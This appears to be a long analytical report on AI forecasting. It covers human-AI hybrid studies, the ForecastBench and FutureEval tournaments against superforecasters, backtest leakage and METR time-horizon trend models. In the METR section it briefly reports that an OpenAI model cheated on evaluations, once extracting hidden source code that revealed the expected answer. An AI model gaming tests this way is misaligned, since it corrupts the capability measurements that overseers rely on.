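The 41% figure needs replication, because the researchers dropped the bitcoin question after seeing the results. They also changed their planned treatment of extreme answers, which would otherwise have dominated the averages. Since everyone had some kind of chatbot, the trial can't show how much better people did with AI than they would have done without it. It also doesn't show whether people with the good assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, which an organiser choosing between a hybrid and a machine would need to know.

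### Adding people to a stronger machine

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared a human-machine hybrid with the machine alone. The study tested how well people and LLMs could rank 30 US technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by the amount they would eventually raise. All the forecasts were made over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the campaigns were still open, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known.

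Each of 19 LLMs read anonymous summaries of 30 projects, about 500 words each, and compared every project with every other one in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each project won. The same comparisons were shared among 346 managers, who made three each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using technology.

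The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.74, and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone. No other pairing of a person and an LLM beat the better of the two either.

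With only 30 projects, this difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Even the much larger gap of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. The result is better evidence that people added no noticeable benefit than that they did harm.

The comparison also gives the single best model an unfair advantage, because nobody knew beforehand that it would be Gemini. Csaszar and colleagues recommend choosing the best model over averaging, but a forecaster would have to guess which model that is. The models' rankings were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.54 between the first sample and a second sample of 26 projects, although Gemini and the GPT-5 models stayed near the top.

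The managers did better when judged by their top picks. The amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, so an investor would care mostly about finding the few big successes. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's. The managers' mistakes were mostly in how they ranked mediocre projects. Someone who wants early warning of rare, large jumps in AI capabilities might likewise care more about accuracy at the extremes than over the whole range.

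The study also prevented people from contributing anything they had learned about a particular project, which is one of the main reasons for involving them. Everyone worked from the same summaries, which left out the backers' comments and the money raised so far. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have suited LLM readers. The researchers combined the rankings only afterwards, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people and models worked together.

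### Adding a machine to a market

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem, because their machine was less accurate than the human forecast. They work at the investment firm Bridgewater, which built the system on OpenAI's o3 model. For each question, ten agents independently search the news and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts only if it assigns high confidence to its revision. The system then moves the result further from 50%, because LLM forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

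The human forecast in this study was the price on a prediction market. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 70 cents, traders are giving the event about a 70% chance. Some traders may use AI, so the price may not be purely human. The researchers took 322 questions from such a market, excluding lightly traded ones, and had the system forecast each at five dates. They call the resulting 1,610 forecasts MarketLiquid.

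On MarketLiquid, the market was more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either. The best weights were about one third for the machine and two thirds for the market, though the 95% confidence interval for the machine's share ran from 12% to 47%. The researchers scored each combined forecast using weights fitted to the other forecasts, which limits the advantage of choosing weights in hindsight. The 1,610 forecasts covered only 322 questions, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts about 1,610 different questions would be.

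The result was different on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The machine scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, while their weighted average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the machine alone. The machine seems to have used the market's information already, since including the market price in its prompt improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075. Averaging the price in again afterwards added nothing.

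Most of these results come from backtests, which test a forecasting method on past events using only what was known beforehand. Backtests can mislead if information about the outcome reaches the forecaster, a problem called leakage. In one case, the researchers asked a search tool for a company's share price as of July 2024, and it returned a price from July 2025. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. Removing every suspicious response from a ForecastBench test raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

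That is reassuring about ForecastBench, but the gain from combining came on MarketLiquid. Leakage there would be especially misleading, because a machine with access to hints of the outcome would appear to have information the market lacked. When the researchers replaced o3 with one of OpenAI's open-weight models, leaks affected 57% of the benchmark.

Alur and colleagues also ran a small test on live questions in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 questions that had closed by late August, the machine scored 0.100 without seeing market prices, and the market scored 0.111. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers didn't report a combined forecast. The test supports the claim that the machine has real skill, but doesn't confirm that combining its forecasts with the market's improves on the market alone.

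### Why the results differ

Combining two sources made the forecast worse in the venture study but better with the AIA Forecaster. The results differed because of how far apart the two sources were in accuracy and how much they had in common.

In the venture study, Gemini was much better than the investors. If two rankings have correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 with the truth and a correlation of r with each other, their equal average correlates with the truth at about (0.74 + 0.45)/√(2(1 + r)). The investors' correlations with the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. At 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which is what the researchers found. The average would have beaten Gemini's 0.74 only if r had been below about 0.29.

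Different weights wouldn't have helped much. With r at 0.58, even the best possible weights give about 0.74, the same as Gemini alone. The investor was less accurate than Gemini, and Gemini's ranking already included most of what the investor got right.

On MarketLiquid, the machine was nearly as accurate as the market, and combining their forecasts would have improved accuracy even though their errors were highly correlated. Giving some weight to a less accurate source helps as long as the correlation between the two sources' errors is below the ratio of the better source's typical error to the worse one's. The published scores imply a correlation of about 0.8, some of which is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes both sources look wrong. The ratio, using the square roots of the Brier scores, is 0.33/0.35, or about 0.94. Even an equal average would have scored about 0.107, better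 than the market's 0.111.

SAGE's result is harder to explain. Its best models were nearly as accurate as the best pool of people who hadn't seen them, and the two tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. Adding the models might therefore have been expected to help by more than the 2% to 3% it did. One possible reason is that many of SAGE's users had already taken a model's forecast into account, much as the AIA Forecaster had already taken the market price into account.

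Choosing the weights will be harder for forecasts of AI. The AIA Forecaster's confidence interval was wide even with 1,610 forecasts, and most questions about AI progress have far less evidence.

### Whether people will keep adding accuracy

Newer systems have surpassed the machines in all four experiments. SAGE used statistical models that predate LLM forecasters, the assistant trial used a model from 2023, and the AIA Forecaster used o3. The venture study, the most recent, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which are also no longer the best models. The experiments can show when combining works, but not how much people would add to today's best systems.

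*AI-Augmented Predictions* compares forecasting to chess. People were much stronger than machines before 1994, could still improve a human-machine team's play for about a decade, and were much weaker than machines after 2004. If forecasting follows the same course, involving people will help only temporarily.

The MarketLiquid figures give a rough idea of when that might happen. If the market's score stayed at 0.111 and the correlation between errors stayed at about 0.8, the market's forecasts would stop improving the combined forecast once the machine's Brier score fell below about 0.074. The correlation probably wouldn't stay the same, though. It could rise as traders rely more on AI, which would make people redundant sooner, or stay low if traders keep finding information that the machine can't.

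The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but the studies tested different things. In the venture study, investors worked alone and didn't improve on the best model. In Ming's pilot study, participants worked with the AI, and a minority who reasoned with it matched or beat a prediction market. A more useful experiment for AI progress would give people access to information the machine lacks, such as experience inside a laboratory, and compare the joint human-machine forecast with the machine's own.

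### Questions about AI in these experiments

SAGE's questions covered politics, disease, economics and science, and the paper doesn't list AI among its topics. Several projects in the venture study were AI products, but the forecasts were about how much money they would raise.

In the assistant trial, one of the six questions was about AI. Participants forecast how many AI papers would appear on arXiv in December 2023. Their average error was 56% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 31% lower with the poor one. Both assistants did badly when asked the question directly, as the good one's answer was 55% too low and the poor one's was more than four times too high. This was a single question about the volume of research, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting what AI systems will be able to do.

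The AIA Forecaster's benchmarks come closer. MarketLiquid includes questions about AI and technology, and one ForecastBench question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion. But the main scores combine these with questions about politics and economics, so they don't show whether the machine or the market was better at forecasting AI.

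## Live tournaments between AI systems and people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by Metaculus, are ongoing contests in which AI systems and people forecast future events. By mid-2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with expert human forecasters in both. FutureEval's result is more reliable because its human and AI forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time.

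### How ForecastBench sets and scores its questions

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half are market questions, which come from four sites where people trade or forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

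In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's code to see how it scores market questions. The organisers draw up the questions ten days before forecasts are due and show entrants the market's price from the day the questions were drawn up.

Entrants in different rounds answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favor those who got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For a market question, this measure is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If that price is 70% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04, so her adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score is better than the market's, and anyone who submits the due-date price scores zero. Dataset questions have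 no market price, so ForecastBench has to estimate their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them.

The published Brier Index reverses the scale so that higher is better. It adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Someone who always says 50% gets about 50. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173, and in August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6. The overall index is a plain average of the market and dataset indexes, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

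### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, it calculated the probability of a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a difference real only when this probability is below 5%. It was 41% for Cassi's system, 16% and 15% for two from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind.

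A test that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none, and the Institute noted that the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping. But the point estimates were also close. Harford's newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gave the overall index as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs without special tuning.

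AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. That was less surprising, because those questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events. Dominus calculated intervals for both as of August 11:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
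|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi's lead is 0.0047, and each interval is more than 0.03 wide, so the ranking could easily reverse.

The index is also misleading over time. In April it was 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the best AI system. The superforecasters' index had fallen by August, although their forecasts were the same, because newly resolved questions had raised the average difficulty by 37%, which lowers everyone's index. Without that change, the best AI system in April has an adjusted score of about +0.002, level with the market, compared with −0.022 for the best in August. AI systems had therefore improved much more than the 0.8-point rise in the index suggests.

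### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim a week later. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has money at stake, but several of its points are good.

Its main objection is that the human scores are out of date. They come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024, working largely alone. Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions and update their answers, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals. So ForecastBench can at most show that machines match superforecasters who work alone and don't update their forecasts, which is an easier standard than the best that people can do.

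Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also said that people and machines have answered entirely different questions, and that AI developers get many attempts. The many attempts matter at the top of the leaderboard, because the best of several hundred entries probably had some luck.

Dominus found that scores can be biased when entrants answer different questions, but that this was harmless here. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so an entrant who happened to get many uncertain questions would look better than she was. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

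This correction can't account for changes in the markets. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI, beating the price by the same margin takes more skill now, and the comparison is biased against the machines.

The forecasts may also have had different time horizons. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date May 10, 2026. If the entry started then, its July ranking is based on questions that resolved within about ten weeks, while some of the superforecasters' resolved questions took much longer.

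Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are as different from dataset questions as the Institute suggests. It points to two of the Institute's examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from a sports database or climate records.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, as evidence that people still have an edge. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.006, and one correct forecast is weak evidence that 100% was justified.

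The Institute had conceded in its original post that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would repeat the mistake. It wants a continuing contest with regular updates, on questions chosen by people who have decisions to make.

### Do the entrants add anything to the market price?

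Good Judgment also complained about copying. A system that slightly adjusts the market price it is given can rank well without doing much forecasting. In an earlier test by the Institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

Seeing the market price greatly improves the scores of ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that competing systems have. Their score on market questions rises from 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%, to 68.1. Dominus calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price lowered their score.

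Dominus's main result is that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market price in their prompt, and that none demonstrably beat it. This wording is a little too harsh, because the test compares entrants with a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. It uses ForecastBench's adjusted score, where zero stands for the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so an entrant that copied the price in its prompt would tend to count as losing to the market. Systems with a search engine could have found the newer price, which is why the Institute uses it as the reference, but the baseline models could not. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries score no better than copying.

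Only Cassi and the superforecasters come close to beating the due-date price. Each does so significantly when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests, which would produce some apparent winners by luck. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair because other people had already singled out these two. This is a good defence of the superforecasters' result, since researchers chose them for their records in earlier tournaments, but a poor one of Cassi's, since the Institute named Cassi for its position on the same leaderboard.

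The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some of their written explanations mention these prices. ForecastBench's market questions therefore mostly measure how much a forecaster can add to an existing crowd forecast. This is useful, but many questions about AI have no market to start from.

Betting is a harsher test. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose 6% from its initial $100,000 between June and September 2026, and that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, a few will do extremely well by chance.

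### FutureEval's paired comparison

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, bringing earlier bot tournaments under a new name. One part tests major LLMs with a standard prompt, and another lets outside developers enter their own bots. Ten professional forecasters with strong Metaculus records also answer some of the same questions as the bots, and this comparison bears most directly on whether bots match people.

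In spring 2026, there were 99 such questions. The professionals had three days to answer each one and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which partly answers Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

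The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave an event 60%, the professionals gave it 50%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(1.2), or about +18. Here higher is better for the bots, and zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for every season. The last column below converts that average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome than the professionals did.

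| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Probability given to the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% less |

The summer interval is an estimate calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were truly equal, a gap of 0.26 or more would occur about 94% of the time.

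The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap with people in the fifth. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, meaning the search tools and procedures around a model, helps about as much as nine months of model progress. Both the scaffolding and the models had improved by the spring.

A near tie does not prove that the bots and professionals forecast equally well, because if scores varied as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero. The average gap also doesn't show how often each side did better or by how much. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from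 nine of the top ten the season before.

A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots had similar scores, but scores fell as more bots were added. Metaculus attributed the decline to the lower skill of the added bots. With 274 bots, the best ten have almost no influence on a median. The weaker bots probably also share many mistakes, since they rely on a few LLMs. Organisers pooling LLM forecasts of AI progress would do better to choose a few by their records than to collect as many as they can.

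### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to anyone. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, which beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million combined.

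This is weaker evidence of parity than the FutureEval result, although it sounds more impressive. A cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and a very large field, so luck plays a big part in who wins. Preseen came third in the spring and missed the top five in the summer. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches.

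Cup points also depend on effort. Forecasters earn the most by staying close to the truth for longest, which favours those who answer every question early and keep updating. Software does this more easily than people with jobs. A bot's standing depends just as much on which forecasters it is compared with. In the spring cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

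In a paired comparison, both sides answer the same questions, and the organisers choose the teams without looking at the results. Unlike a cup ranking, this method cancels out each question's difficulty and gives a confidence interval for the gap between the two sides.

### Why live questions are better than backtests

Live contests are slow. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a FutureEval season takes about four months. Backtests can produce a score the same day, and AI startups use them to tune their systems.

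*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why those scores can be too good. Much of the problem is leakage. The search tool may return a page that someone edited after the event, as happened in tests of the AIA Forecaster. Even if every page is old enough, today's search engine may rank them by what later turned out to matter. For example, a search for old pages about the cruise ship MV Hondius might now favour ones about infections on board, because the ship later had a hantavirus outbreak. The model may also know about events after its official training cutoff.

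The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in October 2026 collects questions that opened in January and keeps only those that have resolved. One is whether a company will go public by the end of 2027. It could only have resolved this early if the answer was yes, so a forecaster who knows how the researcher chose the questions can answer correctly without knowing anything about the company.

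Paleka and colleagues also warn that even a backtest without leaks may not predict real performance. If many questions depend on one election, a system that bets heavily on the eventual winner will score very well, even if it was only lucky. And a developer who keeps adjusting a system to the same old questions will fit it to the quirks of those questions.

Nobody yet knows the answer to a live question, so it can't leak through the model or the search engine. Live contests still have related questions, which Metaculus partly deals with by giving some of them less weight. They also have a milder form of the selection problem, because questions that resolve early tend to have short deadlines or to be about events that happened before the deadline. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions from 2024 had resolved and counted towards their score.

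### How much of this is about AI?

Artificial intelligence was one of 17 subject categories in FutureEval's spring season, but Metaculus didn't publish the number of AI questions or a separate score for them. It broke the results down by question format instead. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, though all three samples were small.

Its example AI questions were about companies and policy, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1. All the season's questions resolved between January and May, so the forecasts extended at most about four months ahead. The summer cup similarly covered whether a US state or an EU country would restrict data centres.

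ForecastBench reports separate results for dataset and market questions, but not for questions about AI. Its data series are mostly about conflict, economics and finance, so AI is more likely to come up among the market questions.

Metaculus could easily publish a separate score for questions about AI, but it would be hard to interpret. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring, ten AI questions in a season would give a 95% interval of about 13 points either side of the average, so a gap as large as the one in Q3 2024 could go undetected. To narrow the interval, Metaculus would have to combine several seasons, and the bots would change during that time.

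For questions about AI that resolve within a few months, the tournament results support using a top LLM forecaster much as one would use a superforecaster. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A research group could therefore ask hundreds of questions about next quarter's benchmarks and deployments, and repeat them every week.

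The case is much weaker for forecasts several years ahead. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted which events would happen as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody has shown that LLM forecasters' skill lasts as long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting startup Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts years ahead, but says competent AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test.

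Matching superforecasters also helps only to the extent that they are right about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts think these misses amount to one large correlated error, because AI capabilities tend to rise together, and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well in most fields, works badly for AI. If they are right, an AI system that has learned to forecast like a superforecaster will make the same mistake. Telling the system to assume faster progress doesn't seem to fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what faster progress would change.

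## Trend models of AI progress and the judgment they contain

A trend model forecasts by extending past measurements, which keeps a superforecaster's habits out of the calculation, but people still choose which measurements to use, where the trend begins and what shape it has. With AI data, these choices can change a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

### Why there is so little data

Few AI models count as data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, of which only 11 set a record. Developers release only a few record-setting models a year, so researchers cannot get more data points through extra effort.

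*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also notes that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months because they saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Benchmarks hard enough to compare today's models are too hard to compare older ones. For example, GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

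METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring a longer horizon requires longer tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people successfully completing only five of those 31, and estimated how long the rest would take. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' time horizons fell for much of 2025. One of METR's researchers said in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

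Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for past models. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models make the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecast based on the old suite could therefore look too cautious when checked against the new one.

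### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has each model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, so its 80% horizon is three hours. With the same h and a shallower slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

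METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much time horizon estimates depend on this curve. It estimates a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. Better results lowered the estimate because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve.

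Other reasonable choices affect the estimate as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. METR also found that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the reduction would be. The largest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite, and the resulting confidence interval often extends a factor of two in either direction.

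METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Cheating also affects the figures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs that involved cheating.

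METR released a new evaluation in November 2026 that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation as evidence both of rapid improvement and of growing difficulty in measuring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to tasks that software can grade may be a poor guide to this kind of work.

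### Choosing where the trend begins

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. To forecast the record a year later, a forecaster could use any of the three doubling times that METR published in January. A doubling time of 88.6 days gives 365/88.6 = 4.12 doublings in a year, which would multiply the horizon by about 17, to 93 hours.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Range from uncertainty about the starting value |
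|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

The last column uses METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. It leaves out uncertainty about the doubling time, so the true ranges are wider.

Starting the trend in 2019 uses the most data and includes several changes in how developers build models. Starting in 2024 gives more weight to current methods but relies on fewer models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* favours the recent trend as a description of the current pace, but predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. That argument supports using the fast trend for the next few months and a slower one after that,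 but the data don't show when to switch.

A METR staff member describes making this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The longer trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month later, she already felt that her January forecasts were much too conservative.

Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. For that date, the fast trend predicts a record of 9.4 hours and the slow trend predicts 6.9 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours is above both, but its estimate without public tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is close to the slow trend. For this one model, the choice of which tasks to count changes the estimate by more than the difference between the two trends.

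Results from the spring favour the faster trends. The fastest trend put the record at 16 hours in April, the middle one in June and the slowest in October. On May 8, METR added the preview of Mythos to its chart along with its warning about values above 16 hours, which suggests that the record was already around that level. But all three forecasts for November are above 16 hours, so METR couldn't have used its January suite to tell which was right.

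Later estimates of the longer-run trends are similar to earlier ones. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

### Is the curve already bending?

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so a forecaster might prefer an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

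Ge and colleagues' curve fits better than METR's exponential when errors are measured in minutes, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models, because even a large percentage error on GPT-4 is only a few minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it.

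The simple curve did badly as a forecast. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record-setting models on either side of that point, in June 2025, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the old suite, but the paper's data end with a model released just before it. Opus 4.5's confidence interval is wide enough to include 200 minutes, but Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against that ceiling. Even the lowest of METR's noise-adjusted estimates for Opus 4.6, which also leaves out public tasks, is over five hours.

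The paper also models a system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for its ability to reason step by step before answering. The product of several S-curves grows at a percentage rate roughly proportional to the number that haven't levelled off. Growth can therefore look exponential for years if a new breakthrough arrives whenever the gains from an old one level off. In this model, base capabilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then slow unless another breakthrough followed.

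This version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. The evidence since then is against an early plateau. From August to October, METR investigated progress inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main figure, which is that Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

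That figure has weaknesses. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. The choice of models matters too. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue for a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, only by leaving out unreleased models.

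Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't responsible. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Extending the curve can't show which explanation is right. Progress could slow when budgets stop growing so fast if the economists are right, or better AI could speed it up further if METR is.

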